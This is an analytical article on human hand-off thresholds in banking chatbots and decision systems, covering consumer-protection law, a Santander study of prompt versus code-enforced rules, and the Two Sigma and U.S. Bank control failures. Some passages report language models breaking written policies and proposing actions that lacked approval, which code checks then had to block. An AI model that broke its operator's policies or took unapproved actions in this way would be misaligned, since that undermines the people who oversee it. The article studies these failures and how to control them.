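Putting a number in the instruction does not solve the problem, because the model still has to estimate its own confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues found large errors in the confidence that models state in words. If that confidence runs 20 points too high, a bank that writes "hand off below 90%" has accepted up to a 30% risk of error instead of 10%.

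### Customers who could not get through

The CFPB's 2023 report collected complaints from people who got stuck because of such rules. One customer, whose card payment was due that day, expected a late fee because the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". Another wanted to contest a debt with a company where they had no account, but the chat kept telling them to log in. The bureau called these cases "doom loops" and found that they often start when the chatbot can't handle a customer's problem and the customer can't reach a human.

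A fallback that only asks the customer to rephrase can produce such a loop. Ruth describes the failed payment in other words, the best score rises from 0.32 to 0.36, and she gets the same request again. She would get out of the loop if the chatbot always handed off the conversation after two failed attempts. This simple rule requires a counter and someone to take the call, but not a better classifier.

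Missed disputes may be worse, because banks have legal duties when a customer disputes a transaction. The report warns that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. If her complaint about a strange charge scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.4, the chatbot treats it as an unrecognised message. The bank may then miss its obligations without knowing that it has received a dispute. The bureau thought people with limited English were at particular risk, so Dialogflow's separate thresholds for each language are worth checking.

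The complaints show that these failures happen, but not how often. The report also cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human after the chatbot failed them. Its source is a magazine article on holiday customer service, so the figure may not apply to banks.

The report's cost figures help explain why a bank might tolerate the problem. It puts the saving from chatbots at about $0.70 per conversation, citing a market research firm's 2017 forecast. If Ruth can't reach anyone and pays a $30 late fee, she loses more than 40 times what the bank saved, and the bank collects the fee. A bank that counted only its own money would have no reason to make it easier to reach a person until customers started to leave.

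The bureau stated in a footnote that the report did not impose obligations or define rights, so the report does not entitle Ruth to speak to a person. But consumer law applies to chatbots as it does to the staff they replace, so a bank may be liable if its chatbot mishandles a dispute.

### The right to a human in the EU

EU law gives consumers a limited right to reach a person. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for instance through a website or an app. If the company uses an online tool to deal with a consumer, she can ask for a human before she signs, and the company has to provide one (Council of the EU, 2023). The preamble gives chatbots and robo-advice as examples of such tools. She doesn't have to show that the chatbot made a mistake, and the right doesn't depend on the chatbot's confidence score.

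The human should be available free of charge during the company's business hours, and must use the same language as the information the company has to provide before the contract. After the customer signs, she keeps the right to reach a person only "in justified cases". The preamble suggests that these could include renewing a contract, serious difficulties, or a need for further explanation of the terms, as long as this doesn't place an undue burden on the company.

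The exceptions are broad. If another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product to customers, only those rules apply. The preamble names the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance. So although the directive mentions robo-advice, it probably doesn't require a robo-adviser that sells ETFs to provide a human. For consumer loans, the law firm Hogan Lovells points to the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which gives customers a similar right when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

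The right also attaches to the initial agreement rather than to everything the customer later does under it. Opening a bank account is an initial agreement, while paying money in or taking it out is an "operation". If Ruth lived in an EU country that had fully carried out the directive, her position would depend on what she was trying to do:

| Ruth's situation | Could she insist on a human under the directive? |
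|---|---|
| She is opening a savings account through a chatbot | Yes, before she signs |
| She is adding a new means of electronic payment to her account | Probably, because this counts as an additional contract |
| She doesn't understand the terms of an account that she opened last year | Possibly, as a justified case |
| A transfer from her existing account has failed | Probably not, unless it amounts to a serious difficulty |
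| She is buying an ETF | Probably not, because investment law has its own rules |

The European right to reach a person is strongest just before a sale, when the company already has a commercial reason to talk to the customer, and weakest for problems with existing accounts or debts, which is what most people in the CFPB's complaints had.

Member states had until 19 December 2025 to write the directive into national law, and the rules have applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, Wilson (2026) reported for the Irish broadcaster Newstalk that Ireland's finance department was still implementing the rules on 3 July. Late implementation matters because a customer with a claim against a private bank generally has to rely on the national law, not the directive itself.

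The directive sets no maximum waiting time, but it puts the burden of proof on the company, so a bank would be wise to log when each customer asked for a human and when one replied. Member states must also act against at least one of three manipulative design practices, one of which is repeatedly asking a customer to make a choice she has already made. Where national law covers that practice, a chatbot that answered every request for a human with "Are you sure I can't help?" could break that law.

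### California's 15-minute rule

California's rule is more specific. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the bill on customer service chatbots became law on 28 September. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*, these businesses must have a website feature that lets customers request a human during regular business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day.

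The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The California State Assembly's *AB 1609* (2026) summarises an April version of the bill, which covered large private businesses that offer goods or services to Californians, apart from certain utilities. That seems to include large banks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* defines a customer as a California resident "as determined by their account address", which suggests that legislators had existing customers in mind. If so, Ruth's failed payment would be a typical case.

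An earlier version allowed only five minutes, which the Reason Foundation criticized as too rigid in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). The objection has some merit, since a bank whose app fails on a Monday morning may get a week's worth of requests in an hour. The final law's longer limit and the option of an appointment partly address this, but they leave some customers waiting until the next day, which would be too late for Ruth, whose payment is due today.

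### Hand-offs by request and by threshold

A right to ask for a human helps customers whom a threshold misses. Suppose a chatbot would answer 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and its threshold sends 40 of those 100 to a human. The other 60 customers get a wrong answer with a high confidence score. If 20 of them notice a problem and ask for a person, the remaining 40 have the same right but are left with bad advice because they don't know they need help. Ruth might well be one of them if the chatbot confidently told her that the minimum payment was enough.

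If the queue for staff gets too long, a bank can lower its threshold so that the chatbot answers more questions itself. It can't lawfully reduce the number of customers who insist on a human this way, so it has to hire more staff, improve the chatbot or make people wait. Suppliers' prices also affect this choice. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which makes each hand-off a little cheaper for the business.

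Requests for a person are easier to check afterwards than thresholds are. An examiner can compare the time when a customer asked with the time when a person replied, without judging whether the chatbot's answer was good. To judge a threshold, somebody has to find out which of the answers above it were wrong.

But the chatbot first has to recognise the request. If Ruth clicks a button marked "Speak to a person", a hard rule can connect her every time. California requires such a feature on the website. The EU directive requires a clearly labelled function for withdrawing from a contract online, but does not require one for reaching a human. So a bank could leave Ruth to type her request into the chat, where the classifier would score it like any other message. If "I need to talk to somebody about this" scored 0.35 against a threshold of 0.4, the chatbot could ask her to rephrase.

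## A bank's experiment: thresholds in a prompt or in code

A bank that uses a language model can put a threshold in the prompt or in program code. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI Lab, compared the two in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*. They concluded that a model should not interpret the policy that is supposed to constrain it. They are probably right, but their headline numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

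### The two arms

The researchers invented 300 cases, split equally among credit applications, fraud alerts, sanctions checks, money-laundering reviews and concentration risk reviews. Concentration risk is the danger of having too much money tied up in one place. Each case has an amount, up to five regulatory flags, and two scores from 0 to 1, one for risk and one for completeness, meaning how much of the necessary information is on file. The system can approve a case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it. Escalating and deferring are both hand-offs. "Decline" here means the bank rejects the case, not that the system gives no answer.

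Both arms used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. In the first arm, the model read a written policy, chose one of the five decisions and gave its reasons. The second arm added eight hard rules that program code enforced whatever the model thought. These are four of them:

| Condition | Decision | When the rule runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Reject | Before the model sees the case |
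| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate | Before the model sees the case |
| Completeness below 0.15 | Defer | Before the model sees the case |
| Completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 | After the model decides, overriding it |

In the second arm, software also sent back explanations that were too short or repetitive, and escalated the case after two failed retries. The model had to choose among three candidate decisions generated in advance, so it could not leave an option out.

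Suppose a company applies for a $400,000 loan. Its risk score is a middling 0.5, but most of its documents are missing, so its completeness score is 0.112. In the first arm, the model has to notice the missing documents, work out what the policy requires and explain its decision. An employee who opened the file would learn almost nothing from one deferral in this arm, which asked for "further review due to the complexity of the situation" and added that more information might be needed.

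In the second arm, the code compares the case's completeness, 0.112, with the threshold of 0.15 and defers the case without calling the model. The explanation comes from a template, which includes both numbers and states that a favorable decision would be possible if completeness rose above 0.15. If the loan were for $1.2 million and the risk score were 0.74, the code would escalate the case instead, because it applies the first rule that matches and the rule on large amounts comes before the one on completeness.

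### How the study counts empty deferrals

A program checked each of the model's deferrals for particular words and features, and gave it two scores from 0 to 1, one for how specific it was and one for how well it explained the problem. A deferral counted as empty if either score was below 0.3. The vague deferral above scored 0.25 for specificity, with 0.15 for mentioning risk and 0.10 for running to more than 30 words, so it counted as empty. Including the word "specifically" would have added another 0.10 and raised the score above 0.3 without telling the employee anything new.

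A third score measured whether the text said what would resolve the case. The researchers combined all three into an information score, using a geometric mean so that a zero on any one gives zero overall.

They ran both arms under four conditions. The table also shows the correlation between the decisions and an answer key, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means guessing.

| Condition | Empty deferrals, policy only | Empty deferrals, with rules | Correlation, policy only | Correlation, with rules |
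|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Risk scores mostly raised | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Cases moved near thresholds | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.29 | 0.53 |

At baseline, the hard rules alone decided 32.7% of the cases in the second arm, and the average information score rose from 0.30 to 0.77.

The drop from 27.3% to 7.4% is based on very few deferrals, because the model seldom deferred under the written policy. Three empty deferrals out of eleven would give 27.3%. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 51 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the baseline difference could be due to chance. Of the four conditions, only the one with missing information shows a statistically clear difference in empty deferrals.

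### Where the improvement came from

The rise in the information score is statistically clear at baseline, but much of it follows from how the researchers scored the second arm. They gave every deferral made by a rule a perfect score without running the checklist, reasoning that the template always states the threshold, the reason and the remedy. That score is generous, because the template shows an employee that completeness is 0.112 and should be 0.15, but not whether the missing paper is a tax return or a passport. The paper's introduction says that a useful deferral should identify the missing data.

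The deferrals that the model still wrote itself were no better than before. The researchers report that about 41% of these were empty, and they acknowledge that the overall gain came from the rules. The 41% doesn't quite fit their other baseline figures. If it were right, the model would have written only about 18% of all deferrals and the average information score would have been at least 0.82, but they report 0.77. If the model's deferrals were instead about as informative as in the first arm, it wrote a third of all deferrals, and about 22% of the ones it wrote were empty. Neither figure suggests that the extra controls improved the model's own explanations.

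Another test supports this conclusion. The researchers rewrote each case with the same numbers but a different order of fields and softer language about risk. The decision changed in 33% of cases under the written policy and 26% with the rules. A rule that uses only the numbers gives the same result both times, so the rules prevented changes only in the cases they covered. Nearly all the changes must have come from the two-thirds of cases that the model decided, about 39% of which would have changed.

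The rise in correlation from 0.43 to 0.88 depends on the answer key, which was also a set of rules. According to the appendix, the key rejects cases with risk above 0.85, approves those below 0.3, and otherwise uses combinations of flags and levels of completeness. The enforced rules also use risk, flags and completeness, and 0.85 appears in both sets. The second arm was therefore partly following rules similar to those used to grade it.

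The two sets differ, though. One enforced rule escalates a case with risk above 0.85 and at least three flags, which the key would mark as a rejection if it used only risk. The appendix refers readers to the study's replication files for the key's full rules, so the paper alone doesn't show how often the two sets agree. The paper also doesn't reproduce the written policy, so readers can't tell whether the model in the first arm was given the same numbers. If it wasn't, the experiment partly compares having the thresholds with not having them.

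It is also unclear which cases the researchers graded. They report accuracy of 42.2% in the first arm and 90.9% in the second, and neither figure corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 300. This suggests that they left some out, perhaps the roughly 60% they describe as legitimately ambiguous. Doing so would favor fixed rules, which should do best on clear-cut cases.

### Missing information and borderline cases

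For the missing-information condition, the researchers cut each completeness score by 30% to 70% and deleted one or two flags at random. With the rules, deferrals became more informative than at baseline, averaging 0.85, but the correlation with the key fell to 0.29. They call this their central finding. A system can keep explaining its hand-offs well while its decisions get worse, so a bank that monitors only one can miss a failure in the other.

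That is sound advice, but the scoring exaggerates the collapse. The researchers fixed the correct answers before they removed the information. If the full file pointed to approval, deferring the stripped file counted as a mistake, even though a careful employee would also have asked for the missing papers. Average completeness was 0.52 at baseline and would have been about 0.26 after the cuts, which is below the 0.3 threshold, so the rules would require a hand-off in a typical case. The template would earn a perfect score for that hand-off, but it would often be wrong according to the answer key.

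Deleting flags did cause a problem. A case with a risk score of 0.95 and a sanctions flag should be rejected, but the rejection rule no longer applies if the flag is missing.

In the near-threshold condition, the researchers moved the risk scores of 60% of the cases to within 0.05 of 0.3, 0.7, 0.85 or 0.9, and set completeness close to 0.3. The rules now decided 53% of cases, but their advantage in empty deferrals narrowed. Any hard rule can treat nearly identical cases differently. A $1.2 million loan with a risk score of 0.71 goes to a human, while the same loan at 0.69 may stay with the model. If the score is only accurate to within 0.05, chance largely determines which happens.

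### Evidence from other models

Apart from Santander's results, another reason to put the threshold in code is that comparing it with the risk estimate becomes a separate step, which an examiner can check without trusting the model's explanation. When the threshold is in the prompt, the same model estimates the risk, interprets the rule, decides whether it applies and writes the explanation that a reviewer will read. If the model misreads the rule, its explanation may well match the misreading.

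There is also evidence that a threshold in the prompt can distort the risk estimate itself. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four models how likely a software patch was to fail and whether to accept it. One prompt said that accepting a bad patch was as harmful as rejecting a good one, so the model should reject at a 50% risk of failure. Another said that accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful, which lowers the threshold to about 9%. The estimated risk should have stayed the same, since the patch and the evidence did, but it changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average.

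Some of this was noise, since a model may give a different estimate when asked the same thing twice. With that noise subtracted, the estimates still moved by 2 to 7 points, a shift that was statistically clear for three of the four models. In one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the exact threshold as its estimate 37 times when the threshold was in the prompt, and never in the matching cases without it.

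Kudum and colleagues then applied the 9% threshold in code, using estimates from either the prompt with unequal costs or the prompt with equal costs. The equal-cost estimates gave lower losses for all four models. For GPT-5.5, the average loss fell from 3.53 to 1.08. But rejecting every patch would have given an average loss of 1.00, and the coded rule accepted almost none. The rule prevented mistakes with large losses, but it didn't make the models good enough to approve patches at that level of risk.

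Models may also ignore the stakes in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost every question. Using code to apply a threshold based on the penalty to their stated confidence improved the results of all ten on a very hard exam.

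*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides the best counter-evidence. Kumaran and his co-authors varied the threshold in the prompt and found that four models used their confidence to follow it. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, the model in Santander's experiment, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions when free to do so. If Santander's model really deferred about eleven times in 300 cases, its rate was also about 4%. Santander may have picked a model that declines unusually rarely, and a different one might have done better with the same written policy.

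Newer models do follow written policies, but not reliably. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke policy violations. The model broke the policy in more than 98% of episodes when it hadn't been shown the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. A bank would therefore have strong reason to include its policy in the prompt, but could hardly rely on the prompt to stop a prohibited payment.

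The same text can have opposite effects on different models. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) had two models draft responses to 200 real security incidents from a financial-sector organisation. Adding the written policy made Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose rule-breaking actions much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. A separate program then removed 466 actions that needed an approval nobody had given, which is unsurprising because it was written to do so. The plans still covered as many of the human analysts' steps as before. *SOCpilot* used real cases with human decisions for comparison, which Santander's study lacks.

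Small changes to a prompt's wording can also affect how often a model answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o withheld an answer to 72% of questions when the prompt urged caution, and to 35% without the cautionary language. An employee who tidied the wording of a bank's prompt could change the system's hand-off rate without meaning to.

A model that applies a policy perfectly today may not do so next month. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on insurance rules with nested exceptions. GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% in March and 100% on the same test in April, under the same name and with no announced change. Another unannounced change could lower the score. The three work for Aethis, a company that builds a rules engine, so they have an interest in the result, but they also report that GPT-5.4 matched their engine's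 perfect score on a harder set of 20 cases.

### Rules that code can't apply

Code can only compare facts that are already in a usable form. Santander's invented cases came with a risk score and a completeness score. In a working bank, an employee or another model has to read the documents and produce those numbers, and the code will apply the rule even if the scores are wrong.

Some policies are hard to reduce to numbers. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan files against a lender's written rules and correctly marked 11 of the 13 exceptions staff already knew about. It also found that one file lacked a required analysis of the borrower's industry risks. Code could have caught that only if someone had first recorded whether the analysis was there.

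*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) sensibly advises enforcing a policy in code whenever its definition is precise enough. It calls policies that exist only as instructions to a model "Pretty Please" policies. "Escalate loans above $1 million if risk exceeds 0.7" is precise enough to enforce in code, but "escalate if the borrower's explanation seems implausible" is not. For the second policy, a model could score the explanation's implausibility without being told the threshold, and code could compare the score with the threshold. The bank could then adjust the threshold without changing the question the model answers.

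### Whether 0.7 is the right number

Santander's experiment can't show whether the bank should escalate large loans at a risk of 0.7, 0.6 or 0.8. The appendix explains why an argument must have at least 10 tokens (word fragments) and why the model gets three candidate decisions rather than five, but it gives no reason for choosing 0.7 or $1 million. The researchers tested how robust their setup was by changing the characteristics of the invented cases by up to 20%, but they did not vary the rules' thresholds.

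They also couldn't have applied Chow's rule, because the invented cases include no losses or reviewers. Nor would their measures reveal a poorly chosen threshold. If someone had typed 0.07 instead of 0.7, the code would have escalated nearly every loan above $1 million, with a clear and accurate explanation each time.

To choose between 0.6 and 0.7, a bank would need to know how loans in that range turned out, including those no human reviewed. Finding this out requires below-threshold testing on real cases. The bank would also need to know how often its reviewers made better decisions than the model.

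Santander has published the framework's code, including its rules, thresholds and checks, under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. An outsider can change 0.7 to 0.6, run the experiment again and count the extra hand-offs, which nobody outside the firm can do with most robo-advisers. However, the thresholds come from a research project, and the bank does not say that it applies them to customers. A bank that did use such thresholds would also have to control who could edit them, because changing 0.7 to 0.9 takes a few seconds.

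## Two Sigma: model settings that staff could change without review

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm with more than $60 billion under management that trades on forecasts from computer models. Its case concerns the settings of those models, not chatbots or hand-offs. It is relevant here because the detailed public record shows what can happen when a firm controls changes to the code of a system that guides investment decisions, but not changes to the numbers the code uses. A bank that keeps its chatbot's thresholds in configuration could make the same mistake.

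The main source is an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced that a pair of Two Sigma companies had settled charges of failing to address known vulnerabilities in their models. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, so they are the regulator's account, not a court's verdict.

### Code in one place, parameters in another

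According to the order, each model's code was stored in a file that only engineers could update. Its parameters, the numbers the code reads when it runs, were stored in a separate database that many employees could overwrite. Keeping the two apart lets a researcher retune a model without waiting for engineers to release new software, but changing the parameters can also make the same code behave like a different model.

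The firm had to approve a new model before trading on it. One check required the correlation between the new model's forecasts and those of existing models to be below a set threshold. Two Sigma wanted new models to complement its existing predictions, not duplicate them, Stempel reported for Reuters in September 2025. If ten models repeat one forecast, a firm that believes they are independent may bet as though ten separate analyses had agreed. Small changes to a model already in use went through a shorter process than new models did.

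Two Sigma keeps its models secret, but an invented one can show how much depends on a single parameter. Call the existing model's forecast *M*. A researcher has found some new information, *N*, which is unrelated to *M* and varies half as much. Her model starts with *M* + *N* and subtracts a share *k* of the old forecast, so that its own forecast is

(1 − *k*) × *M* + *N*.

The correlation between this forecast and *M* is (1 − *k*) / √((1 − *k*)² + 0.25). When *k* is 0.9, the correlation is 0.20, so the model passes a check that rejects correlations above 0.5. After the approval, somebody sets *k* to 0 in the database. The correlation rises to 0.89, so the new model is now nearly a copy of the old one.

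The approval file still gives a correlation of 0.20, which was correct when the researcher submitted the model but no longer describes the live model. An examiner who checked that figure against the threshold would find nothing wrong, because nobody has changed the threshold. Comparing the code with the approved code wouldn't help either. She would have to look up *k* in the database or measure the live model's correlation again.

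A shorter route for small changes also needs a good definition of "small". Lowering *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the correlation to 0.37, and lowering it again to 0.7 raises it to 0.51, which is over the threshold. Each edit changes one digit, so a firm that sorts changes by how much of the file they alter would call both minor. It would do better to sort them by how much they alter the forecasts.

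### From the first warning to the discovery

Two Sigma employees had recognised the vulnerabilities by March 2019. They told the firm that many colleagues had unrestricted access to the database, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). The firm did not address the problem until August 2023.

In the meantime, a researcher named Jian Wu allegedly exploited the weakness. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), which announces a lawsuit against him, his secret changes began in November 2021. By then the firm had known about the weakness for at least two and a half years.

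In May 2022, an employee accidentally overwrote parameters, which changed how the firm's models behaved. The accident should have shown that the weakness was real. If the SEC's dates are right, Wu had been changing parameters for about six months by then, and the firm did not discover his changes for another fifteen months.

The delay is hard to explain. Wu has blamed the weak controls on a long dispute between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. In March 2023 the firm disclosed that the tension between them was affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering work. The dispute may have contributed, but the disclosure came four years after the first warnings, and a firm can usually limit who can write to a database even while its founders disagree about their succession.

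### Recording a change and reviewing it

In response to the accident, the firm introduced a ticket system in June 2022 that recorded requests to change parameters. But the order found that staff then made the changes without anyone reviewing them.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example files a ticket reading "Set *k* to 0 in model 12." An engineer, who may not know what *k* does, enters the new value and closes the ticket. The record accurately lists the researcher's name, the date and the exact change, but nobody has asked why she wants the change, whether the model would still pass the correlation check, or whether the people who approved the model would object.

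If the firm later suspects the researcher, it can use a record like this to find out when *k* changed and which trades followed. The record might also deter her, but only if she expects somebody to read it. A review has to happen before the change takes effect, and the reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the request and the authority to refuse it. An examiner can get a rough idea of whether a firm reviews tickets or only records them by asking how many it turned down last year. If it turned down none out of 3,000, it probably only records them.

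Banks could easily confuse the two. A compliance officer may be reassured by the change logs that cloud services offer, but Two Sigma had a log for the last fourteen months of the alleged scheme.

Accounts differ on how the firm finally noticed. According to the order, it was through monitoring of the database. Stempel writes that employees saw higher-than-expected correlations between Wu's models and others, and *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zuckerman and Chung (2023), gives the same account. Both may be true, since one clue could have led to the other. The firm could have done the same checks much earlier, because the stored values and the models' forecasts were its own data.

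### Who gained, who lost and who paid

Wu's changes affected at least fourteen models. According to Stempel, Two Sigma relied more on Wu's models because it believed they differed enough from the rest. As a result, the firm bought and sold securities in amounts and concentrations that did not match its intended strategies.

Some funds made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others lost about $165 million. The firm's own figures were slightly higher, at $450 million in gains and $170 million in losses. Zuckerman and Chung took those figures from investor letters and people close to the matter. Two Sigma's executives and employees had invested in some of the funds that gained, while clients bore most of the losses.

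On those figures, the changes left the funds $280 million better off in total. A manager who watched only the firm's overall profit would have seen no reason to investigate. But the gains in some funds did not compensate clients whose own funds lost money. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts while the SEC was still investigating.

The two companies also agreed to pay penalties of $45 million each. The SEC found that they had breached their duties to clients by leaving known vulnerabilities in place for years, lacked adequate written procedures for them, and failed to supervise the employee who made the changes.

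The $90 million also covers a separate violation, so it doesn't measure the cost of weak change control alone. Two Sigma had required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency, which could discourage whistleblowers. That violation is also somewhat relevant to the database, because staff had known about the open access since 2019 and an outsider could hardly have learned of it except from one of them.

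### The case against the researcher

On 11 September 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The press release *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges three kinds of deception: changing parameters after the firm had released his models, testing the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and making further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm found out. The SEC sued him the same day, alleging that he said the models produced unique forecasts when his changes made them replicate the forecasts of others.

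The alleged motive was pay. Wu could edit the settings and stood to gain millions if the results looked good. By his own account, he earned $2.8 million in 2021, and authorities put his pay for 2022 at $23.5 million. Stempel reports that Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million in performance grants but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses. The SEC wants Wu to give up his gains, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business. Prosecutors are also seeking his Manhattan apartment, according to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

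Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and his whereabouts were still unknown on 24 September 2025. The criminal charges and the SEC's civil claims against him were still allegations at that point, and the settlement with Two Sigma did not decide them.

Wu had petitioned in December 2023 to make Two Sigma name the employees who had talked about him to investors and journalists. In the petition, he denied responsibility for the losses, which he attributed to "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. That case ended in 2024.

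His complaint about the controls resembles what the SEC later found. It also leaves unclear what made his changes unauthorised. One person close to the matter told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had adjusted only the models' calibration (the tuning of their settings), not the models themselves. The reporters could not establish whether the firm had a policy against unapproved calibration changes. Aaron Brown, an industry veteran with no knowledge of the case, told them that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for changes to either calibration or models.

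Brown's standard seems right, because *k* in the invented model is only a calibration setting, yet it determines whether the model is new or a copy. Without a written rule, though, a firm will find it harder to distinguish misconduct from normal practice. If Wu's colleagues did edit their models freely, that would help him against the charge of making unauthorized changes. It would help much less against the charges of misleading tests and concealment, because a habit of skipping approval doesn't entitle anyone to misstate what a model does.

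The firm paid and prosecutors charged the researcher, but neither case was against a manager responsible for the parameters. The public accounts do not identify a threshold owner or anyone else whose job was to approve each parameter and answer for it.

### Four missing controls

Two Sigma's case involved weaknesses in four change-control safeguards, each of which can fail while the others work.

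| Control | The weakness at Two Sigma | What could still get past this control |
|---|---|---|
| Limited write access | Many employees could overwrite parameters | An engineer who enters whatever a ticket requests |
| Approval of each change | Staff carried out tickets without review | A false description that the approver believes |
| Independent test | Wu allegedly tested his own models on misleading data | A change that somebody makes after the test |
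| Comparison of live values with approved ones | Altered parameters could stay in use for months | A bad value that somebody approved |

The pension chatbot hands off a question when its confidence is below 94%. Suppose a manager wants to lower this threshold to 82% to shorten the queue for advisers. If the bank limits write access, he has to ask an engineer to make the change. If it also requires approval, the engineer has to wait until the threshold owner agrees. She might have good reason to agree, but she would at least know that some customers will now get a warning instead of an adviser.

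With an independent test, she would know how many such customers to expect. Somebody other than the manager would run the chatbot at both thresholds on the same past questions, chosen without his help, and count the hand-offs and wrong answers. If the manager chose the questions, he might pick simple transfers that the chatbot nearly always gets right, and 82% would look harmless.

Comparing live values with approved ones is probably the cheapest of the four. Every night, a small program compares the threshold the chatbot is using with the approved number. If one is 82% and the other 94%, it alerts the threshold owner. The check works whether the cause was fraud, a typing error or an emergency fix that nobody reversed. It could have caught Two Sigma's accidental overwrite within a day.

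The approved values and the history of past values must be stored where the people who edit the live values can't change them, or a dishonest employee could alter all three. Wu allegedly made further changes to hide what he had done, which suggests that he could still alter the models after the firm began to suspect him. In a database that kept only current values, restoring the original ones would have removed much of the evidence.

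The nightly comparison would also miss a supplier's update that raises the chatbot's confidence scores without changing the 94% threshold. The bank could catch this by asking the live chatbot the same 200 pension questions every week. If the chatbot handed off 60 of them when the threshold owner approved the system but hands off only 25 now, someone should find out why before more customers move their pensions.

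## U.S. Bank: alert limits set by the number of staff

From 2004, U.S. Bank used software to pick out unusual transactions for its money-laundering investigators, and for years it limited how many they saw based on the size of its investigative staff. The software determined which cases reached a human, as a chatbot does when it hands off some questions and answers the rest, though its purpose was detection rather than advice. Unlike at Two Sigma, where an employee allegedly changed settings without the firm's knowledge, the people in charge at U.S. Bank chose the limits. Their reasons became public when the bank's parent company settled a criminal case.

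The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* gives the fullest account. U.S. Bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, accepted it as true, so it is firmer evidence than the SEC's findings on Two Sigma, which the firm neither admitted nor denied. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, gave its own account in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

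### How a transaction reached an investigator

US banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that it involves money from crime or has no lawful purpose. U.S. Bank looked for such transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. Once a month, a tool called the Security Blanket scored each transaction on how unusual it was for that customer. The bank also ran 22 rules, called "Queries", to detect particular signs of suspicious activity. An alert from either tool was meant to be handed off to an investigator, who would examine the activity and decide whether to file a report.

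On the software vendor's recommendation, the bank had the Security Blanket produce a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than an alert for every transaction above a set score. Under a quota, the score needed to trigger an alert changes from month to month. Suppose the quota is 500, and the 500th-highest score is 82 in February and 91 in December. A transfer that scores 85 gets an alert in February but not in December, only because more of the other transactions scored high that month. If a bank grows and its quota doesn't, the threshold tends to rise. U.S. Bank grew while its quota fell from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009.

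A "tuning committee" made these cuts. It kept no minutes of its meetings on the Security Blanket, but the reason usually recorded in project memoranda was that investigators' time was better spent on Queries because they were more likely to find suspicious activity. That argument is reasonable, but the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts, and the minutes of the meetings on those caps record no reason for them.

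Two other practices further reduced the number of alerts investigated. According to FinCEN, an account that had produced an alert in the past 90 days could not produce another from a Query, however suspicious its new activity looked. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. For wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to open. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for wire activity, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. The bank had no written procedure for choosing which alerts to open until its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked about it in April 2014.

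### How staffing set the limits

For much of this period the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had 32. The bank acknowledged in internal documents from as early as 2005 that the alert limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

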